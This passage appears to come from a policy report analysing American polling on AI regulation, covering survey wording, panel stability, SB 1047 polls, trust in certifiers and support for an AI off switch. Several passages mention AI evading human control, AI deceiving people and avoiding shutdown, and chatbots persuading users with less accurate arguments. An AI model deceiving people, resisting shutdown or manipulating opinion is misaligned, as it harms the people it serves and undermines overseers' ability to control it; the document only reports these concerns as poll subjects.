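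The "more concerned" share in Pew's surveys was 51% in 2024 and 52% in 2026. Gallup found that the share of Americans who call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% to 70% over the same two years, while views of AI's effects ended up more negative. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University reported that AI use was rising and views of AI were becoming more negative.

Yet frequent AI users are more positive about it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 54% of those who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. The gap remained after the center accounted for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion. Having heard a lot about AI made no difference once the center also accounted for use. YouGov found the same pattern in June 2025, when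 27% of weekly users expected negative effects on society, compared with 47% of all adults.

These findings are compatible, because even a real softening effect would barely change the national total. The share of adults who use chatbots grew by 16 percentage points. If negativity among these new users fell from the non-users' level to the light users' level, which was 14 points lower, the national total would fall by 0.16 × 14, or about 2 points. If it fell to the heavy users' level, the total would fall by 4 points. Even these may be overestimates, since light users were about as negative as non-users in the center's spring survey (47% and 46%). Pew's surveys cannot reliably detect a drop of 2 points, so the flat total does not prove that familiarity has no effect. It does suggest that wider use will not reverse a large majority within a few years.

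Young adults' views are harder to explain with the familiarity hypothesis. Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT. But McClain and Park report that the "more concerned" share among people under 30 rose from 39% in 2024 to 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026. In Gallup's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who say AI does more harm than good rose from 27% to 47% over the same two years. If familiarity softened their views, something else outweighed it. Concern about jobs is a plausible explanation, since the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce employment rose by 12 points in Pew's surveys between 2024 and 2026.

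Using AI also seems to do little to improve people's views of specific projects. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 60% of heavy users and 64% of non-users opposed a data center in their area. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reported that a majority opposed data centers even though regular use of AI tools had increased.

### Stable totals and stable people

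A poll total can stay the same while many people change their minds. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people whether the government has done too little to regulate AI, and 600 say yes. When the pollster asks the same people a year later, 110 of the 600 have switched to no and 110 of the other 400 have switched to yes. The total is still 600, or 60%, so the two totals alone would not show that 220 people had changed their answers.

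Pew's national "more concerned" share has been flat since 2023, at 52% in both 2023 and 2026, because changes among age groups largely canceled out. The share rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. The drop among 50- to 64-year-olds, which continued in each of the three years, is some of the best evidence that concern about AI can decline. Greater use is an unlikely explanation, because this group uses ChatGPT less than younger adults do.

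A pollster has to question the same people again to learn how many of them changed their answers. Most repeated surveys don't report this number, and some can't because of their design. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) describes a survey that asked the same questions in 2021 and 2023 but excluded anyone who had taken part before. The Annenberg Public Policy Center did question the same people again, and 1,241 of them answered both of its 2026 surveys.

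The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports how closely the two sets of answers match as a correlation, which is 1 if the first answer perfectly predicts the second and 0 if it predicts nothing. The correlation is 0.54 in the example above, where 220 of 1,000 people switched. The center found correlations of 0.55 for data centers and 0.64 for the expected impact of AI on the country. These questions had five answers, so a move from "somewhat" to "strongly" also lowers the correlation. But the 0.64 covers only 1,089 people, apparently because the center left out those who were not sure.

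Opinions on AI's impact were about as stable as people's reports of how often they use AI, for which the correlation was 0.66. Answers this stable are far from random, but many people could still have changed theirs within four months. The center published no correlation for its question on regulation. Among the people it interviewed twice, the share saying the government had done too little rose by 3.4 points, which is just within the margin of error. No published study appears to have followed the same Americans' views on AI oversight for several years, the period that matters for a mandate requirement.

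### Converse on unsettled opinions

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) that many survey answers are not settled opinions. He used a study that interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. When they were asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, their answers matched about as well over four years as over two. If people had gradually changed their minds, the four-year match would have been weaker. Converse concluded that a small group had firm views that never changed, while everyone else answered more or less at random because an interviewer had asked.

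Christopher Achen, another political scientist, objected in 1975 that the fault lay largely with the questions. A person with a steady opinion may answer a vague question differently on different days because the question doesn't quite fit what they think. Achen found that opinions looked much more stable once he allowed for this kind of error. Annenberg's panel can't show whether the same is true of opinions on AI, because Converse's test needs at least three rounds of interviews and the center has published results from two.

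Some evidence suggests that opinions on AI were unsettled at first. *Support for AI Development* cites a 2018 survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe in which 28% neither supported nor opposed developing AI and another 10% did not know. But random answers alone cannot produce today's large majorities. If 40% of respondents picked yes or no by tossing a coin, they would add 20 points to each side. For yes to reach 70%, the other 50 points would have to come from the 60% of respondents with real opinions, so 83% of that group would have said yes. In practice, people without firm views probably follow a recent news story or a politician they like, which can push the total in either direction.

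If Converse's argument holds for AI, support for keeping strict oversight would depend on what voters had heard lately, such as news of an accident or a medical breakthrough, or a party leader's change of position. Strict oversight would not by itself change opinion steadily. Voters asked to loosen the rules could then approve one year and refuse the next, and polls taken long before the vote would be a poor guide to the result.

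### The thermostatic model

Christopher Wlezien proposed a more orderly relationship between opinion and policy in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. In the same way, Wlezien argued, the public calls for more of a policy when government supplies too little and for less when it supplies too much. This is the thermostatic response, and he wrote it as a simple subtraction:

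R = P* − P

P* is the amount of a policy the public wants, P is the amount it has, and R is its demand for more. Wlezien tested the model on American opinion about government spending. When defense spending rose, public demand for further increases fell.

AI oversight could be scored from 0 (none) to 10 (a complete ban). If the present level is 2 and the median voter wants 6, then R is 4 and most people tell pollsters that the government has done too little. If a new law raises oversight to 6, R drops to 0 and the median voter says the amount is about right. If Congress bans the technology instead, R becomes −4 and the median voter wants looser rules, even though that voter's preferred level is still 6.

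The model therefore predicts that today's majority for more regulation would shrink if oversight became strict. Voters would be unlikely to block loosening indefinitely if the restriction went well beyond what the median voter wanted and the proposal moved the rules closer to that point. But the prediction depends on P*. If the median voter wants a ban, a ban brings R to 0 and creates no demand for loosening. P* can also move, as it may have done in 2023, when concern jumped without any comparable change in federal rules. The prediction also requires voters to notice that oversight has become stricter, which they may not do if the rules concern safety tests inside a few companies.

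Five years of polling cannot test this prediction, because measuring how opinion responds to policy requires policy to change, and oversight of AI stayed light throughout. The thermostatic model predicts a steady majority for more regulation under light rules, but the same majority would appear if no amount of regulation could satisfy the public. Nuclear power, which governments have regulated strictly for decades, offers a longer record. To test the prediction for AI, a pollster would need to ask Annenberg's question about regulation before and after strict rules took effect.

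## How far question wording and persuasion move the answers

Nobody can yet compare opinion before and after strict AI rules take effect, but pollsters can describe different rules to the same people and see how their answers change. The fullest attempt is the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels on June 10 and 11. Large majorities wanted some oversight whichever alternative the question offered, but support for a temporary ban on more powerful AI was 63% in one question and 21% in another.

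### Standards, a ban or no regulation

The institute described three policies. Mandatory standards would make companies build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including guardrails against bioweapons and against AI evading human control. A ban would make it illegal to build anything more powerful than today's AI until research had proved it safe. With no regulation, all responsibility for illegal activity would fall on users. Respondents chose between two policies at a time and made similar choices about data centers in their community.

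| Choice | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a temporary ban | 66% to 21% | 13% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 20% |
| Data centers with AI safeguards or without AI rules | 73% to 6% | 21% |
| No data centers or data centers without AI rules | 57% to 21% | 22% |
| Data centers with AI safeguards or no data centers | 47% to 38% | 15% |

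If every respondent answered all of these questions, at least 42% chose the ban over no regulation but did not choose it over safety standards. Most of them probably wanted protection from AI, and the ban was the only protection offered when the alternative was no regulation. The 63% is good evidence that few people would accept an absence of rules, but not of how many would keep a ban if they could replace it with safety standards.

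Data centers allow a cleaner comparison, because the institute worded the local ban identically in both questions. Support for the ban fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included safeguards. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which gives the full wording, records a drop of 18 to 20 points among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. But Republicans then preferred data centers with safeguards to a ban by 54% to 29%, while Democrats split evenly at 44%. The institute also writes that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans accept a local data center with guardrails, but the only other choice in that question was a data center without AI rules.

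The safeguards in the question covered AI safety, security, transparency and help for displaced workers, but not energy costs, which the Annenberg Public Policy Center lists among communities' concerns about data centers. Some of the 19-point drop may therefore reflect the reassuring description more than safeguards that address people's objections. The center's own question, asked in February and March, didn't mention AI rules and included a neutral option. It found that 49% opposed a local data center, 21% supported one and 30% were neutral. The institute's question had no neutral option, so people with neutral views had to pick a side or say they weren't sure.

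### Eight questions on federal oversight

The AI Policy Institute reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions. Support was highest for mandatory standards over no regulation. It was lowest for government testing of advanced models for national security risks, in a question that gave an argument on each side.

These questions differ in policy as well as wording, so the range overstates the effect of wording alone. Four of them concern a government safety review before release. In one, the institute simply asked people whether they supported the review. In the other three, it set the review against voluntary testing, light-touch oversight or a focus on AI's opportunities. Support stayed between 65% and 69%. The share opposed varied more with the alternative offered. Only 8% chose no regulation over standards, but 19% to 24% chose milder alternatives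 such as voluntary testing or standards set by companies.

A question with a middle option can support opposite readings. On state AI laws, 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI, 20% wanted to let states set their own rules, and 50% wanted to let them regulate until Congress passes a federal law. The institute adds the 50% to the 20% and reports that 70% want states to keep some authority. Someone who favors a single federal law could add the 50% to the 16% and report that 66% would accept an end to state regulation at some point.

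### Doubts about the survey

The AI Policy Institute favors regulation and wrote in a 2024 press release, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, that it set out to "both gauge and shape public opinion". Its description of mandatory standards names two frightening dangers that they would address and no costs. The wording in its toplines gives no objection to any policy in the three main pairings, although the institute says that most of its policy questions paired each option with its strongest objection. If respondents saw the questions in the published order, they had also just read about cyberattacks, bioweapons and the loss of human control. The 78% and 66% figures for standards are therefore probably too high.

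In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), the technology policy think tank ITIF makes a similar complaint about a survey by another pollster, Blue Rose Research. The survey made people choose between helping workers, even if that limited technology companies' profits, and helping the companies, even if they profited while eliminating jobs. ITIF argues that the choice wrongly assumes workers and companies cannot both gain, and that most people offered it will naturally side with the workers. The AI Policy Institute's choice between standards and no regulation has a comparable weakness, since many opponents of strict rules would accept voluntary testing. But the institute also offered milder alternatives, and these lost by at least 38 points.

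The sample is another source of doubt, because the institute bought access to online panels through a supplier, Cint Exchange. According to Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?*, some polls have serious problems with respondents who don't answer in good faith. The institute gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. And random clicking would add a few points to unpopular answers, so it can't explain why only 8% chose no regulation.

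The institute's margin of error is 4.2 points, compared with 3.1 for a simple random sample of the same size, so its 1,007 respondents give about the same precision as 540 randomly chosen ones. At that precision, the 9-point lead of data centers with safeguards over a ban is only slightly larger than chance could plausibly produce. In 2023 the institute hired YouGov to repeat some of its questions and got similar results. But YouGov's panel is also opt-in, so this check would not reveal any error that the two samples share.

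A Fox News poll from December 2025 is a better check because it drew its 1,001 registered voters at random from a national voter file. Balara reports that 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The three government options total 61%, close to the 62% in the institute's survey who preferred government-led safety standards. In that survey, 24% preferred company-led standards.

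So the doubts about the institute's survey mostly concern the true size of the majorities for standards. They matter less for the fall in support for the data center ban, since the same kind of respondents, and probably the same people, answered both questions.

### Rival polls on one California bill

Groups on both sides polled California voters in 2024 about Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take safety precautions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The American Prospect collected the polls from May to August.

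| Poll of California voters in 2024 | Support for the bill |
|---|---|
| Lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill, May | 77% |
| AI Policy Institute, July | 59% |
| AI Policy Institute, early August | 65% |
| Bold Decision, promoted by the California Chamber of Commerce, August | 28% |
| AI Policy Institute, late August | 70% |
| AI Policy Institute with a skeptic of regulation, September | 62% |

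Respondents to the poll the Chamber promoted first read that AI could bring $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs to California. They then read that the bill could make small startups pay tens of millions of dollars in fines and might drive companies out of the state. The American Prospect pointed out that the bill applied only to developers spending more than $100 million on training a model. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the full wording, which includes no argument for the bill. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called the question a push poll, meaning a survey designed to persuade people while appearing to ask their opinion. Even with this wording, only 46% opposed the bill, while 26% were neutral.

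Critics also questioned the polls that showed wide support. The AI Policy Institute responded by co-writing its September poll with Dean Ball, the policy analyst who later debated Tegmark. After reading a description of the bill and a short argument from each side, 62% of 1,018 likely voters supported it and 25% opposed it. After the pollsters presented further arguments, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. When the pollsters named prominent people and organizations on each side, the split was 48% to 33%. The supporters' lead shrank from 37 points to 26 and then to 15, though the three questions were not identical. Voters in a real campaign would hear both arguments and endorsements, so the 15-point lead may be the most realistic guide to a vote.

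People are also less likely to say they would vote for a measure than to say they support it. In the July poll reported in the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI SB1047 California Poll Topline* (2024), 47% said they would vote for the bill, 12 points below the share who supported it.

### Competition with China

Opponents of strict AI rules often argue that such rules would hand China the lead in AI. This argument has less effect in polls than its prominence in politics might suggest. About 8 in 10 voters in the December Fox News poll still preferred a careful approach over rapid advancement. Change Research polled 2,702 registered voters on a similar trade-off in April 2026. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority preferred stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead. Republicans were less supportive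 than Democrats, but more of them wanted regulation than opposed it. Change Research had found a similar majority in March 2025.

The AI Policy Institute also had respondents read an argument that shared international safety standards could slow American progress while China continued without restrictions. Afterward, 55% still supported the standards and 26% opposed them. Republicans supported them 49% to 33%. Support was weaker than in any of the eight questions on federal oversight, so the argument about China may have persuaded some people. Respondents also read that agreements could give foreign governments influence over US companies, which may have reduced support too.

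Fear of foreign rivals can also increase support for restrictions. In the same survey, 71% prioritized keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and preserving a strategic advantage, while 17% prioritized giving developers the freedom to innovate.

Many voters care about the race with China. In June 2026, 43% of the 3,488 adults surveyed by the Pew Research Center (2026) said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and 22% said it was not too or not at all important. According to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, a majority rated US leadership as crucial. Many people seem to want both leadership and safeguards, and to pick safeguards if they have to choose. A survey for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers with an interest in restricting AI, also found that guardrails were more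 popular than leading China in technology. Jones (2026) first reported the results in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*.

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an older experiment that tested several messages about an AI arms race with China. Most did little to change people's preferences, but one led to a 27% reduction in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI.

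### Experiments with policy features and arguments

When respondents choose between two ready-made policies, it is hard to tell which feature they are reacting to. A conjoint experiment addresses this by varying several features at random. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports one conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States. Each person compared pairs of proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal prioritized either innovation or safety, put either the government or technology companies in charge, and worked at either the national or the international level.

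Respondents chose proposals that prioritized safety 12 percentage points more often than those that prioritized innovation, about four times the effect of either of the other features. Because the researchers assigned features at random, roughly half of the pairs had the same priority on both sides. The 12-point gap across all pairs therefore means that about 6 in 10 people chose safety when the priorities differed. That majority is much smaller than the 8 in 10 in the Fox News poll, perhaps because people also had to weigh other features and had read a balanced account of AI's risks and benefits. But the preference for safety was stronger in the United States than in most of the other countries, so the American majority was probably larger than 6 in 10. Americans also preferred government authority to company authority but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

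Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulating AI and raised support for subsidizing it. Political scientists at the University of Zurich showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines describing AI as a catastrophic risk increased fears of catastrophe, but participants remained more worried about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation.

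General arguments for deregulation can sound appealing when no alternative is offered. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of almost 6,200 people by the Institute for Family Studies, which has opposed federal efforts to block state AI laws. The institute showed voters statements by public figures without naming the speakers. 35% agreed with a statement by the White House adviser David Sacks that the country should clear away red tape to help its AI companies win, and 21% disagreed. Yet in the AI Policy Institute's survey, only 8% preferred no regulation to safety standards. Many people apparently dislike red tape in general but still want the specific rules that a pollster describes to them.

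### Party endorsements

If voters take their views on AI from party leaders, a change in one party's position could quickly turn many of its supporters for or against looser rules. The evidence is suggestive but mostly indirect. The AI Policy Institute's September 2024 poll listed two leading Democrats, Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco mayor London Breed, among the California bill's critics, and Elon Musk among its supporters. Before voters saw the names, 61% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans agreed more with the bill's supporters. With the names, 50% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans did. Democrats may have been following Pelosi and Breed, but the pollsters did not assign the names at random, and the accompanying arguments also changed.

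Views of the current government may have a similar effect. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, 67% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted government-led safety standards. When the question described tests that the federal government was already arranging with AI companies, Republicans were more supportive, by 65% to 56%. Some Democrats may have objected to the Trump administration carrying out the tests, although that question also emphasized national security, which tends to appeal to Republicans.

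Toscano and Stone randomly assigned each respondent to read about either a Democratic or a Republican candidate for Congress with one position on AI. Respondents then said whether this position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Supporting liability for AI companies for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Republican-leaning voters in the most Republican states turned against Republican candidates who supported blocking state AI laws, while those in Democratic states favored such candidates. The experiment measured how a policy affects support for a candidate, so it can't establish whether a party's endorsement changes people's minds about the policy. Toscano and Stone also warn that people's reports of how their vote would change shouldn't be taken too literally.

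Views of AI companies have split along party lines since Trump returned to office. Democrats and Republicans rated the companies about equally in 2024, but by 2026 Democrats had become much more negative and Republicans more positive (Washington Times, 2026). The parties' leaders may have caused the split, or each side may have reacted to the administration's policies and the companies' support for them. A registered experiment, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, which ran from August to November 2026, may help explain such differences. Participants were asked to think about aspects of their identity, such as their economic position, before giving their views on AI policy. No results have been reported yet.

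### Conversations with AI chatbots

AI chatbots can change political opinions, which would matter in any vote on how to regulate their makers. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to talk with one of six chatbots about either a policy topic or travel, without instructing the chatbots to persuade anyone. People who discussed AI policy topics, such as how humanlike chatbots should be and which sources they should use, moved by an average of 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 0.94 for topics such as taxes, energy and voting. The larger movement fits the view that opinions on AI policy are less settled. But the averages count movement in both directions, so the net change in public opinion would be smaller. Some of the movement may also arise because people give slightly different answers when they answer the same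 question twice.

A chatbot whose operator wants to persuade people can shift their answers more systematically. Orchinik and Rand tested this on housing and 15 other political questions in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026). In most cases, they told the chatbot to argue against the person's initial view. Without a warning, participants moved about 8.4 points toward the chatbot's side on a scale from 0 to 100. A short notice that chatbots can be set up to persuade and may present information selectively cut this movement by 48%. None of the questions concerned AI policy, where a warning about AI might also affect what people think of the policy itself.

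The London School of Economics reports on larger experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain and 19 AI models. Chatbots were most persuasive when they packed their arguments with facts and evidence, but those arguments also tended to be less accurate. Conversations with two of the models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month after one experiment, 36% to 42% of the initial effect remained. A conversation shortly before a vote would therefore influence it more than one held months earlier.

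### Opinion before and after deliberation

In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answers questions, studies balanced material, discusses it in small groups and with experts, and answers the same questions again. Hewitt and colleagues compared their chatbot results with four such polls, including one from 2023 in which 393 Americans discussed AI chatbots. In that poll, the standard deviation of answers on a scale from 0 to 10, a measure of how much people differ, fell by 0.13 points. It rose by 0.10 points when people discussed the same questions with a chatbot. Across all four polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points.

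Other exercises have recorded larger changes, but under less representative conditions. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that 53.1% of participants in a Taiwanese exercise changed their stance on whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data. The organizers had chosen the five statements that most divided people online, and the disclosure statement produced the most changes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50% to 70% among 89 attendees at a public event at Harvard in March 2026. The attendees had chosen to come, and there was no comparison group.

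Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked 746 people to divide an AI safety budget among four priorities. Participants changed their preferred division more after personally joining a discussion with AI agents than after an agent represented them. The task presupposed spending on safety, so it measured changes in priorities, not in support for oversight.

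### Firm support for oversight, conditional support for a ban

Support for some oversight of AI changes least with wording and persuasion. When the AI Policy Institute's respondents had to choose between a ban and no regulation, only 17% chose no regulation. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people rated proposals above the midpoint of the scale even when the proposals included less popular features, such as company self-regulation. Many critics of existing rules also want some regulation. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyzed a 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany and estimated that 72.9% of those who considered the European Union's AI rules too strict still wanted legal requirements for AI.

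Support for stopping development depends much more on the alternative offered. In Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll, which also offered a slowdown, 30% chose a temporary stop. That is closer to the 21% who preferred a ban to safety standards than to the 63% who preferred a ban to no regulation. Many voters who support a ban might therefore agree to replace it with safety standards but refuse to lift it without a replacement.

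## What people say would satisfy them, and whom they would believe

Many people who want AI restricted say they would accept fewer restrictions on a condition, usually that someone first shows the technology is safe. If they mean it, a public veto would end once voters believed the condition had been met. Few voters can test an AI model themselves, so they would have to rely on someone else's judgment, but polls find that most Americans distrust both the government and the companies on AI.

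### The poll released with the Statement on Superintelligence

FLI's poll, published with the Statement, covered this condition. The firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 adults by text message and online panel from September 29 to October 5, 2025. Respondents read descriptions of "expert-level AI", which works as well as skilled human experts on many kinds of tasks, and "superhuman AI", which would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that supporters of superhuman AI expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) groups respondents' views on how each kind should be developed.

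| Answer | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming it can be controlled and made safe | 40% | 34% |
| Answers that Bryson Gillette classed as ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | 12% | 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% | 5% |
| Unsure or no answer | 4% | 4% |

The figures for normal business processes and for unsure respondents come from subtraction. Bryson Gillette says it selected all respondents randomly, but some came from an online panel, so the true margin of error may be wider than the 2.2 points it reports.

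The most quoted result, that 64% oppose developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, combines the first two answers. FLI's press release described the whole 64% as wanting to wait for scientific agreement, although nearly half of them chose "never". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported the two answers separately. (FLI is a donor to Transformer's publisher.) Only the 34% made their support conditional, and the answer they chose didn't specify who would confirm that the AI was safe and controllable, or include the Statement's second condition, strong public buy-in.

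Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) counts only the 5% who answered "as quickly as possible" as supporting the status quo, and Tegmark said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. But AI companies could reasonably call what they do now normal business. Including the normal business answer raises support for the status quo to 16%, which is still a small minority.

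People who knew more about AI were stricter. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on 16 questions about what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 72% gave one of the first two answers about superhuman AI, compared with 49% of low scorers. Some questions concerned AI's ability to deceive people and avoid being shut down, so a high score partly reflects awareness of the dangers. Even so, teaching the public more about AI is unlikely to win consent on its own.

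### Three statements about human control

In its June 2026 survey, the AI Policy Institute also asked voters whether they agreed with three statements. The table shortens the second and third.

| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| There should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems | 86% | 6% | 9% |
| There is a serious risk of losing control of AI as it grows more powerful, and Congress should ensure this risk is addressed | 84% | 7% | 10% |
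| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control of it | 82% | 8% | 10% |

Acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with survey statements, may inflate all three figures because respondents saw no opposing statements or drawbacks. An off switch sounds like common sense, and disagreeing takes more thought than agreeing. The statement about Congress also combines a claim about risk with a demand for action, so people who accepted only one had no accurate answer to give.

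But acquiescence alone can't explain majorities this large. Suppose 30 of every 100 respondents would have agreed with anything. For 86 to support the off switch, 56 of the other 70, or 80%, must have supported it on its merits.

A February 2026 survey of 1,004 likely voters, published with the Pro-Human AI Declaration, allows a rough check on acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement a survey presents. Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) reports that 83% agreed that human operators must be able to shut down powerful AI systems promptly, and 3% disagreed. The same voters also chose between two short passages, one calling for human control and a dependable off switch, and the other for letting AI run with more independence because speed and scale matter. They preferred the first by 77% to 11%. The lead was 80 points on the first question and 66 on the second.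 Acquiescence may explain part of the difference, though the passages also covered more than shutdown.

People can agree with the third statement without supporting a ban. Only 21% of the same sample preferred a temporary ban to safety standards. If everyone answered both questions, at least 61% agreed that companies must demonstrate control first but did not choose the ban. Some of them may have thought the ban went too far, and others may have thought the standards would meet their condition.

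It is also unclear what would count as a guaranteed off switch. The AI Policy Institute named no mechanism in its question, though its report lists several, including control over the specialized chips that AI runs on, withdrawal of access to a model already in use, and cutting the power to a data center. An inspector could confirm fairly easily that a data center's power can be cut. It would be far harder to confirm that a superhuman system could never prevent this, and experts dispute whether that can be proved at all. The 86% probably includes some people who would accept the inspector's report and others who would want proof that the system could never prevent a shutdown.

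### Government and companies as judges

The federal government could certify that AI is safe, but 67% of Americans have little or no confidence in its ability to regulate AI, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* reports that 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The global average was 54%.

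AI companies know the most about their own models, but the public trusts them little more. In the Pew Research Center survey, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. Gallup found that 27% trusted businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly in 2026, down from 31% in 2025 but higher than in 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41% in a year.

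A political party could not easily vouch for AI either, since 39% of adults trust neither party on the issue. Labow also reports that 31% approved of how President Trump was handling AI.

Although confidence in the government is low, more people want it to have the final say on AI safety than want the companies to. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) describes a June survey of 1,690 adults. Asked who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree over safety, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies, and 35% were not sure. Eighty percent wanted the federal government to have the power to block the release of a risky system.

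Verasight also asked about a real dispute between the US government and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The two were then at odds over the safety of a new model. Asked whom they trusted more to determine whether the model was safe, 30% of respondents chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, but 56% said they didn't know enough to have an opinion. Most voters might also not notice a safety certificate unless a campaign brought it to their attention.

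### Whether trust follows the party in power

The party whose supporters had more confidence in government regulation of AI changed between 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and 2026, when Trump was. The table gives the shares with little or no confidence, counting independents who lean toward a party as its supporters.

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
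|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Republicans were 16 points more skeptical of the government than Democrats under Biden, and Democrats were 13 points more skeptical than Republicans under Trump. People may trust a regulator more when their own party runs it, but two surveys are weak evidence for this, and the two administrations also had different AI policies. Democrats may have been judging what Trump's government did about AI, in which case a Republican president who regulated more strictly could regain some of their trust.

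Confidence in companies moved in the same directions, although an election doesn't change who runs them. Axios (2026) reported that every AI company in a Harris poll of corporate reputations except Anthropic had shifted to the right. Voters may now associate most of the industry with the Republican Party. But Gallup found that Republicans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% between 2025 and 2026, so the association can't be very strong.

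Under Biden, 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government, and under Trump, 61% of Republicans did, so most people in each party lacked confidence even when their own party held the presidency. A change of president would therefore change which voters believed a federal certificate, but might not produce a majority who did. A certificate endorsed by administrations of both parties might convince more people, but the second endorsement could not come until the other party won the presidency.

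Democrats' doubts about the regulator have not reduced their demand for regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 80% of Democrats thought the government had done too little, and Pew found that 74% did not expect it to regulate AI well. At least half of Democrats therefore probably hold both views. Many of them might vote for strict rules and then reject the government's assurance that it was safe to relax them.

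### Independent experts and international bodies

Independent experts get the most support in nearly every poll that includes them. A Gallup survey (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*) asked who should test AI systems for safety before release. Of the respondents, 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company. The shares add up to more than 100%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one. In the Verasight survey, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before they are used.

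Experts rank first in other surveys, but by different margins. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that 71% trusted independent experts to govern AI, 61% technology companies, 51% federal agencies and 37% elected officials. In Anthropic's own survey of the US public, as reported in LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey*, only 43% trusted independent experts to make decisions about AI and 15% trusted AI companies. Trust in companies is about four times as high in Fathom's survey. The wording must account for much of this difference, since "technology companies" includes makers of popular phones and software. Fathom, whose figure for experts is the higher one, also argues for giving outside experts a larger role in AI oversight.

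"Independent experts" may poll well partly because they are unnamed, so each respondent can imagine someone they already trust. Opponents of a real certifier's decision would look into who that person is, who employs them and who funds them.

Surveys show mixed support for international oversight of AI. In the Bryson Gillette survey, international scientific organizations ranked first, and national regulatory agencies a close second, when people were asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. But Americans were more divided about the European Union. The Pew Research Center found that 43% of them trusted it to regulate AI and 40% did not, while the median across 25 countries was 53% to 34%. In Fathom's survey, 49% preferred international coordination on human-level AI and 41% preferred that the United States keep full control of its own course.

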